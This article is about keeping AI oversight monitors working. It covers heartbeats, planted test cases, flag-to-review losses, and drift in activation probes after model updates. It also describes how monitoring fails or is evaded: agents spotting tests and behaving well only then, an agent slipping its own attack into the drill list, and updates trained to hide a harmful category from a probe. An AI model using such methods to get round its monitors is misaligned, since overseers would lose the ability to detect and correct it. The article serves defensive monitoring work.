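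A heartbeat shows that a monitor is running, but the monitor may be reading the wrong stream. After a configuration error, it might read the logs of an idle test server while the company's agents work elsewhere, and its heartbeats would still arrive on time. A more useful heartbeat includes evidence of work, such as the number of records scored since the last message and the versions of the model and probe. The receiver can compare that number with a separate count from the agents' side. If the agents wrote 12,400 log entries in an hour and the monitor scored 6,150, about half the entries were not scored. Khatri's overloaded probe lost about half its activations in this way, and a plain heartbeat would not have shown the loss. The receiver should run on a different machine from the monitor and send alerts by a different route, because one fault could otherwise disable both. Heartbeats also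 need a freshness check, because an intruder can replay them.

Anthropic had an outage that heartbeats might well have missed, because the filters apparently kept running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which mentions flagged traffic, a single internal setting switched off both the blocking of flagged requests and the logging, so flagged requests never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A harmful test request from a contractor's account could have revealed the fault at once, because nothing would have blocked it.

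### Planted cases

A planted case is an example of misbehaviour that an operator inserts on purpose to see whether an alert follows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes precedents in other fields. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples without being told the known results. For AI companies, the report proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and human reviewers.

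A planted case tests only the parts of the monitoring system that come after the point where it enters. An operator who pastes a harmful transcript into a reader model's prompt tests the reader but not the software that collects transcripts. To test collection as well, the operator has to have an agent take the harmful steps in a sandbox connected to the normal logging system. Similarly, a probe test has to start with text that the monitored model processes, because feeding stored activations to the probe would bypass the model.

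The table compares the methods on six faults. Its entries are inferred from how each method works, on the assumption that the planted case enters at the start of the path.

| Fault | Heartbeat | Watchdog | Record counts | Planted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor crashes | Detects it | Restarts the monitor | Detect it | Detects it |
| Scoring hangs but other parts run | Misses it | Detects it only if the scoring part resets the timer | Detect it | Detects it |
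| The monitor reads a test server | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it if the totals differ | Detects it |
| A setting discards all alerts | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Detects it |
| Alerts go to a former employee | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Detects it if somebody has to reply |
| A new model makes the probe's scores meaningless | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it | Usually detects it |

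The operator needs a list of planted cases so that nobody shuts down a service because of a test. Monitors and reviewers shouldn't see the list until they have responded. Agents shouldn't have write access to it, because an agent could add its own attack and staff would then dismiss the alert as a drill.

### From a flag to a person

If a company plants test cases only in the systems it monitors, they can't reveal that its other systems are unmonitored. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found that OpenAI's training runs were unmonitored when their testing began. OpenAI says it has since extended coverage. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has also extended its monitoring, to most other forms of internal agent use.

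If the list of transcripts to scan is incomplete, the missing ones go unmonitored. When Anthropic searched its cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which models had reached real systems over the internet, its first scan left out one set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts.

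The usual test of a monitor covers only part of the path from transcript to human review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines offline monitoring, in which models read transcripts after the agents have acted and pass suspicious ones to people. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach human review, and later filters can discard flagged ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

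The difference matters because losses at each stage multiply:

P(a person recognizes the attack) = c × f × e × h

As a made-up example, if a monitor covers 95% of activity and flags 80% of the attacks it sees, half of those flags survive the later filters, and a reviewer recognizes 90% of the attacks that remain, then a person recognizes about 34% of all attacks (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). The company could still truthfully report that its monitor flags 80% of the attacks it sees.

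The real value of e could be much lower. According to figures Pistillo and colleagues collected from Anthropic's reports, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. If software picked those 50 at random, a flagged attack would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Anthropic's filters presumably do far better than chance, but the company has not extensively evaluated its summarization and human review steps. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends that they make synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

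An alert can also arrive too late. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also warn that many alerts could arrive at once. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, they would take 100 weeks to review at 50 a week, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

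### How many misses mean an outage

A single missed case doesn't prove that a monitor has stopped, because healthy monitors miss some cases too. If a healthy monitor catches 80% of planted cases and the cases are independent, the chance of k misses in a row is 0.2^k, which is 0.0016 for four misses and 0.00032 for five. An operator who wants the chance of a false outage alarm below one in a thousand therefore has to wait for five in a row.

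With one planted case an hour, the fifth miss comes between four and five hours after the monitor fails, or 4.5 hours on average. To detect an outage within ten minutes, the operator would have to plant a case every two minutes, or 720 a day. Planting more cases would also cause more false alarms, since each new case can complete a run of five misses. A healthy monitor would produce such a run about once in 3,900 cases on average, or roughly every five months at one case an hour.

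Easier cases reveal a failed monitor sooner. If a healthy monitor catches 99% of blatant examples, the chance that it misses two in a row is one in 10,000, and the average delay with hourly cases falls to an hour and a half. But a monitor that has lost most of its ability to detect subtle attacks may still catch every blatant one, so the operator also needs difficult cases. The five-miss rule takes longer to detect partial failures. If the monitor's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, a run of five misses would take about 30 cases on average.

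As with sampled records, an operator who has seen n catches without a miss can be 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate for such cases is below about 3/n, or 1% after 300 catches. When n is small, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. If these count as four independent tests, they support 95% confidence only that the scan misses fewer than 53% of similar incidents. The evidence is weaker still because the company already knew what those four looked like.

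The rule assumes independent cases, so thirty copies each of ten scripts provide far less evidence than 300 different attacks. The rule also covers only the stages that the test reached. If reviewers can handle 50 cases a week, reviewing all 300 would take all their time for six weeks. An operator could instead run most cases through only the automatic filters and send a few each week to reviewers, but the estimate for human review would then improve slowly.

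### Tests that look like tests

An AI agent may recognize that it is being tested, which a fictitious weapon on an X-ray screen can't do. If the agent recognizes a planted temptation and behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch, and an operator who counts the lack of an alert as a miss may wrongly suspect an outage. The monitor may also flag a synthetic transcript because it looks artificial, which would make its measured catch rate too high. Pistillo and colleagues expect these tests to overstate detection in real use, since both human reviewers and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

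Researchers therefore try to make synthetic transcripts look real. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 500 transcripts of agents that steal model weights, sabotage research or gain access to private data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each transcript from a scenario with a task and a harmful goal. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether it looked realistic, and the process repeated until the transcript passed. The final transcripts include small details such as errors and recoveries.

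*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also uses Claude Sonnet 4 to tell real transcripts from synthetic ones. In the prompt, a researcher claims to have forgotten which kind a transcript is. This gives an ordinary reason for the question, so that the model is less likely to treat it as a test.

Claude Sonnet 4 is only one model, and a newer monitor may detect details it missed in a transcript that passed. Before relying on planted cases, an operator could mix them with real transcripts and test whether the monitor's own model can tell them apart. If it does much better than chance, the catch rate on planted cases is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches real attacks. Recorded incidents, which OpenAI uses alongside simulated attacks, avoid this problem because they really happened. But there are few of them, and a developer who has adjusted the monitor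 to catch them can't also use them as an independent test.

Even a realistic set of cases goes out of date as agents get new tools and attackers find new methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that findings about internal monitoring can age quickly because companies keep changing their set-ups.

### Probes after a model update

An activation probe can stop working without any change to its software. Developers fit the probe's weights w and bias b to the activations h of one model. If the company updates the model, the probe still computes w·h + b and returns a score on time, but the updated model may represent the same meaning with different activations.

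Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes fixed while updating the models, which gave 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update, and measured the AUC, here the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of combinations, depending on the method. After quantization alone, it fell that much in about 2%. Across all updates, personal-data probes had the most large drops, in 57% of their combinations, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

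The new model's activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. In a sample of 42 combinations, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A less demanding repair, which uses unlabelled text to map the new model's activations back to the old model's, worked in all 111 combinations that needed repair.

The AUC can also stay high while the alarm fails, because it depends only on how the scores rank, not on the threshold. Suppose the scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts. If the update instead lowered every score by 1, the threshold would flag only 0.04% of harmless prompts, and many harmful prompts would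 also fall below it.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found changes of this size between public versions of real models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one. The table shows the two most extreme results, both from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter models.

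| Update | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to its instruction-tuned version | 0.917 to 0.911 | 1.0% to 15.1% | 39.6% to 79.1% |
| Instruction-tuned version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | About 1% to under 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |

Planted harmful cases would have exposed the second update, which halved detection. But they would have made the first update look like an improvement, because the probe caught twice as many of them, while false alarms on a million harmless prompts would have risen from about 10,000 to 151,000. An operator therefore has to plant harmless cases too. Across 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Eight of those ten were in the first group of nine comparisons, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The other two were in the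 second group, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, though the two groups also differed in their data and prompt formats.

Whether probes still work after a model update depends partly on how their performance is measured. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports that probes trained on base models still work on models derived from them. Shire and Kim note that this study judges the probes by AUC, and that the probes, at their default threshold, more often flag harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) says that probes normally need retraining when a company changes models, and looks for kinds of probes that don't need new labels.

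Training a model against its own monitor can move the signal further. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the weights of refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during fine-tuning. At 90 degrees, the old and new probes measure unrelated directions. When researchers left the probe unchanged, the model's activations shifted until the probe no longer flagged them.

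Shire and Kim offer a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the new model, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before and after the update. Then

G = Q((T − μ_new)/σ_new) / Q((T − μ_old)/σ_old)

where Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution above z. G estimates how many times more harmless prompts the probe now flags, and the operator investigates if it is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the first group of updates, tested at many layers, this check detected 92% of the harmful changes and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule that looked only at the AUC detected 2%.

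The operator can then reset the threshold using the same stored prompts. Doing so brought false alarms back to 1% in all nine comparisons of the first group. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 prompts in a set of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A malicious developer of the update could also evade the check. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe while leaving the scores for other prompts almost unchanged. This worked for one of the three categories they tried, in three of five attempts. Neither the AUC rule nor G revealed it, but a reserved set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did. However, they designed this test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it.

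Every update also restarts the count of planted cases, because 300 catches on the old model are weak evidence about the new one. At one case an hour, 300 cases take twelve and a half days, so a company that changes its model every week would never reach 300. It could instead run a stored set of harmful and harmless prompts through the new model and its probe before release, which takes minutes. The hourly cases would then test the rest of the path.
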